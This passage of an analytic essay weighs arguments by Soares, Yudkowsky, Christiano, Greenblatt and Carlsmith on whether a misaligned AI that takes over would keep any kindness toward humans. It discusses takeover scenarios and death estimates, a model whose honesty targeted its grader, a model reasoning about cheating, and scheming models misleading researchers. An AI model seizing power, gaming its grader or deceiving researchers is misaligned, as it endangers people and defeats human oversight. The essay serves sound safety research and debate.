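Finally, Soares argues that kindness may not survive reflection. An AI that examines its own motives will find conflicts among them and have to resolve them. He imagines one that is nice when it thinks about particular people but favours ruthless choices when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might decide that the game theory is correct and remove its niceness. Another AI might notice that it is nice only to people it can see through its camera, and stop being nice to them instead of becoming nice to everyone. A far more intelligent mind might also come to think that "what humans want" is a confused idea and stop caring about it, just as people who stop believing in gods no longer worry about what the gods want.

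On the other hand, an AI that starts out caring a little would have a reason to avoid changes to itself that it would now find horrifying. Reflection can also make someone kinder, as in one of Soares's own examples, where a person who enjoys mocking an out-group but has a slight doubt about it may think it over and stop. This supports his claim that small differences at the start can have large effects, but that sensitivity makes the outcome uncertain, so it doesn't justify confidence that kindness would disappear.

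### Why Christiano expects some kindness

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and Christiano thinks they would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources protecting the preferences of weak agents. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. They would therefore have to be confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind than humans.

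Human kindness is only one example and could be a fluke. If people who love art predict that AI systems will love art too, they have picked that trait because they happen to have it. Christiano replies that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, whatever its own traits, has a reason to ask whether the AI will be kind.

He also argues that selection has almost no effect on such tiny amounts of kindness. Whether any kindness appears then depends on which solutions training finds easily, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Developers also train models to imitate human writing and reward them for pleasing people, whereas nobody was trying to make humans kind as they evolved. And if an AI ends up with many different motives, at least one of them is more likely to be kind.

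Human behaviour is less reassuring when kindness requires a large sacrifice. People spend some money on protecting animals but far more on eating them. Christiano claims only that people don't kill animals for arbitrarily small benefits. Similarly, a tiny amount of kindness might stop an AI from killing people as a by-product of building factories, but not if killing them helped it win control.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. This includes cases where the AI doesn't care about people but someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would pay it to spare them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was competing with other AI systems or never got round to acting on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death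 from industrial expansion. Counting every cause of death, including the struggle for control, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die passively as industry expanded around them. All these numbers are guesses. But if Levin is right about the fighting, it matters less whether an AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on people, because the outcome would depend mainly on what the AI did while people could still threaten it.

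### Many ways to give people what they want

Soares's main answer to Christiano is that an AI could care about people's preferences in many ways, and few of them would be good for us. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien species would also rather teach it about friendship than satisfy its preferences. If so, humans aren't kind in Christiano's sense, and Christiano's argument has no other example of that kindness.

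Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They give three examples, meant as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI could grant every human wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It could hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it could count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI's other preferences to distort any small preference for preserving people. Even humans who care about conservation might remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to edit us.

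Christiano replies that kind people consult those they are trying to help, and change the plan if those people hate it. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own life, and an AI could do that without a perfect theory of what people would want if they were wiser. Soares worries about a subtler failure, in which people agree to each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

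This failure is different from extermination. Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them. Christiano asked whether people would survive, while much of Soares's answer concerns whether their lives would be worth living.

The outcome also depends on whether kindness is something the AI tries to maximise or a limit on what it will do. An AI that wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible might replace people with creatures that are easier to please. Refusing to override people's wishes wouldn't give an AI that motive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, made a similar distinction about honesty in a talk in December 2025. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie even if it would save them from telling five more later, because they reject lying itself rather than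 trying to minimise the number of lies. Such a limit can still fail if the AI has a strong long-term goal, because the AI may search for a harmful plan that the limit doesn't cover.

### Whether training removes kindness as models improve

Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were less intelligent than we are. If evolution had continued to shape those motives after people became clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, it might eventually have made us less kind. AI training does continue as the model becomes more capable.

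This argument works only if kindness lowers reward during training. A clever model may be able to work out when to cooperate without a kind impulse, but selection doesn't remove a trait just because it has become useless. If kindness lowers reward by 0.01 points and the learning rate is 1, the share of kind outputs falls from 99% to 1% in about 920 replicator steps. With a reduction of a trillionth of a point, the same fall takes about nine trillion steps.

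Christiano agrees that a model would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. The model that Jiao and colleagues trained to exploit a cooperative opponent shows how this could begin. Developers might create the same pressure by training agents to negotiate for profit. But in ordinary chat training, kindness to the user usually raises the score, so training is most likely to erode kindness towards people whose interests don't affect the score, such as the supplier in the refund example.

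Even that kindness could survive training if the model acted on it only when this didn't lower its score, as with a refund model that spares the supplier whenever its score is unaffected. Similarly, an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on kindness would have almost as much left for its other goals. But this kindness doesn't raise the score either, so it could disappear by chance or as a side effect of training on something else.

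Competition between AI systems after training could also remove any slight kindness they had, as Hendrycks's argument about natural selection suggests. A patient system might keep its kindness by competing as hard as its rivals and acting kindly only once it was secure, but this would help people only if they were still alive by then.

### Human concepts and alien motives

Soares's premises are most convincing if an AI's motives develop from material that has little to do with people. Carlsmith questions whether they do in an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. A language model, however, learns what honesty and harm are during pretraining, before post-training shapes its motives. Carlsmith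 accepts that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks that learning them early makes the model more likely to develop motives built around them.

Carlsmith finds some support for this in how current models behave. Their good behaviour carries over fairly well to new situations, and when they misbehave, they mostly pursue goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or surviving. Researchers also find many internal features that people can interpret, though these are naturally the easiest ones to notice. In the talk, he also cites emergent misalignment, because a model trained on bad code seems to infer something about what kind of person would write it. He argues that pessimists who took the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard should also take the better behaviour of later chatbots as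 evidence that it is easier than they thought.

He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models are alien in important ways. He points to an OpenAI model whose reasoning about whether to cheat was full of odd phrases such as "disclaim marinade". His main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what follows from this. Image classifiers can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, an AI with strange motives could be safe if it refused to seize power in every situation where it actually had the chance. Developers would then not need to rely on the kindness of an AI that had already taken over.

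Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general argument from human data on another page of their book's website. They agree that learning from human text makes an AI more likely to care about things that humans have concepts for, but say that this doesn't help much. They compare it to a million monkeys with typewriters trying to produce the works of Shakespeare. The monkeys would still fail if they only had to write the first act of *Hamlet* and someone corrected their spelling, even though their odds would be astronomically better.

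This comparison assumes that the odds of kindness start out astronomically low, which is the point in dispute. It also treats human concepts as separate pieces that training jumbles together, but the persona experiments suggest that traits tend to come in familiar human combinations. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, warning that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It may act nicely because its present options are limited, and a much more powerful system would have options that no character in its training text had.

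### Which premises experiments can test

The easiest premise to test is that other traits can produce behaviour that looks kind. When Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about its grader, the model's honesty changed too, so at least part of this apparent honesty was aimed at pleasing the grader. The same method could show whether a model's apparent kindness has a similar cause.

Researchers could learn how much kindness depends on contingent details by training many different models and comparing how they treat weaker parties. Liu and colleagues found that teaching a value had similar side effects in four base models, which is some evidence that values don't depend on every detail of a network. But all four models learned from human text, so the result provides little evidence about minds that develop in some other way.

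Researchers could test the premise about empathy by checking whether a model uses the same internal features to represent a setback to its own task and a setback to someone else's. They could then weaken those features and see whether the model becomes less helpful to others. If so, the model would have something that works a little like human empathy, regardless of what it feels.

Reflection is much harder to study. In Zhong's experiment, the 60 copies of a small model that graded themselves underwent a crude kind of self-modification and developed very different characters. This fits Soares's claim that small differences can have large effects, but the copies weren't reasoning about which values to keep. A closer test would have a capable model revise its own alignment target over many rounds, giving reasons for each change, while researchers recorded whether its concern for weaker parties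 grew or shrank. Even this couldn't show what a far more intelligent system would conclude using concepts that present models lack. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming model would deliberately mislead researchers about how it will behave in new situations.

The amounts of concern in dispute are also too small to measure. If a model's concern for people changed one choice in a trillion, no test could distinguish it from a model with no concern. Tests can measure larger concern, but only at small stakes, and as with risk aversion, a model's choices at small stakes don't determine what it would do if helping people meant giving up a galaxy.
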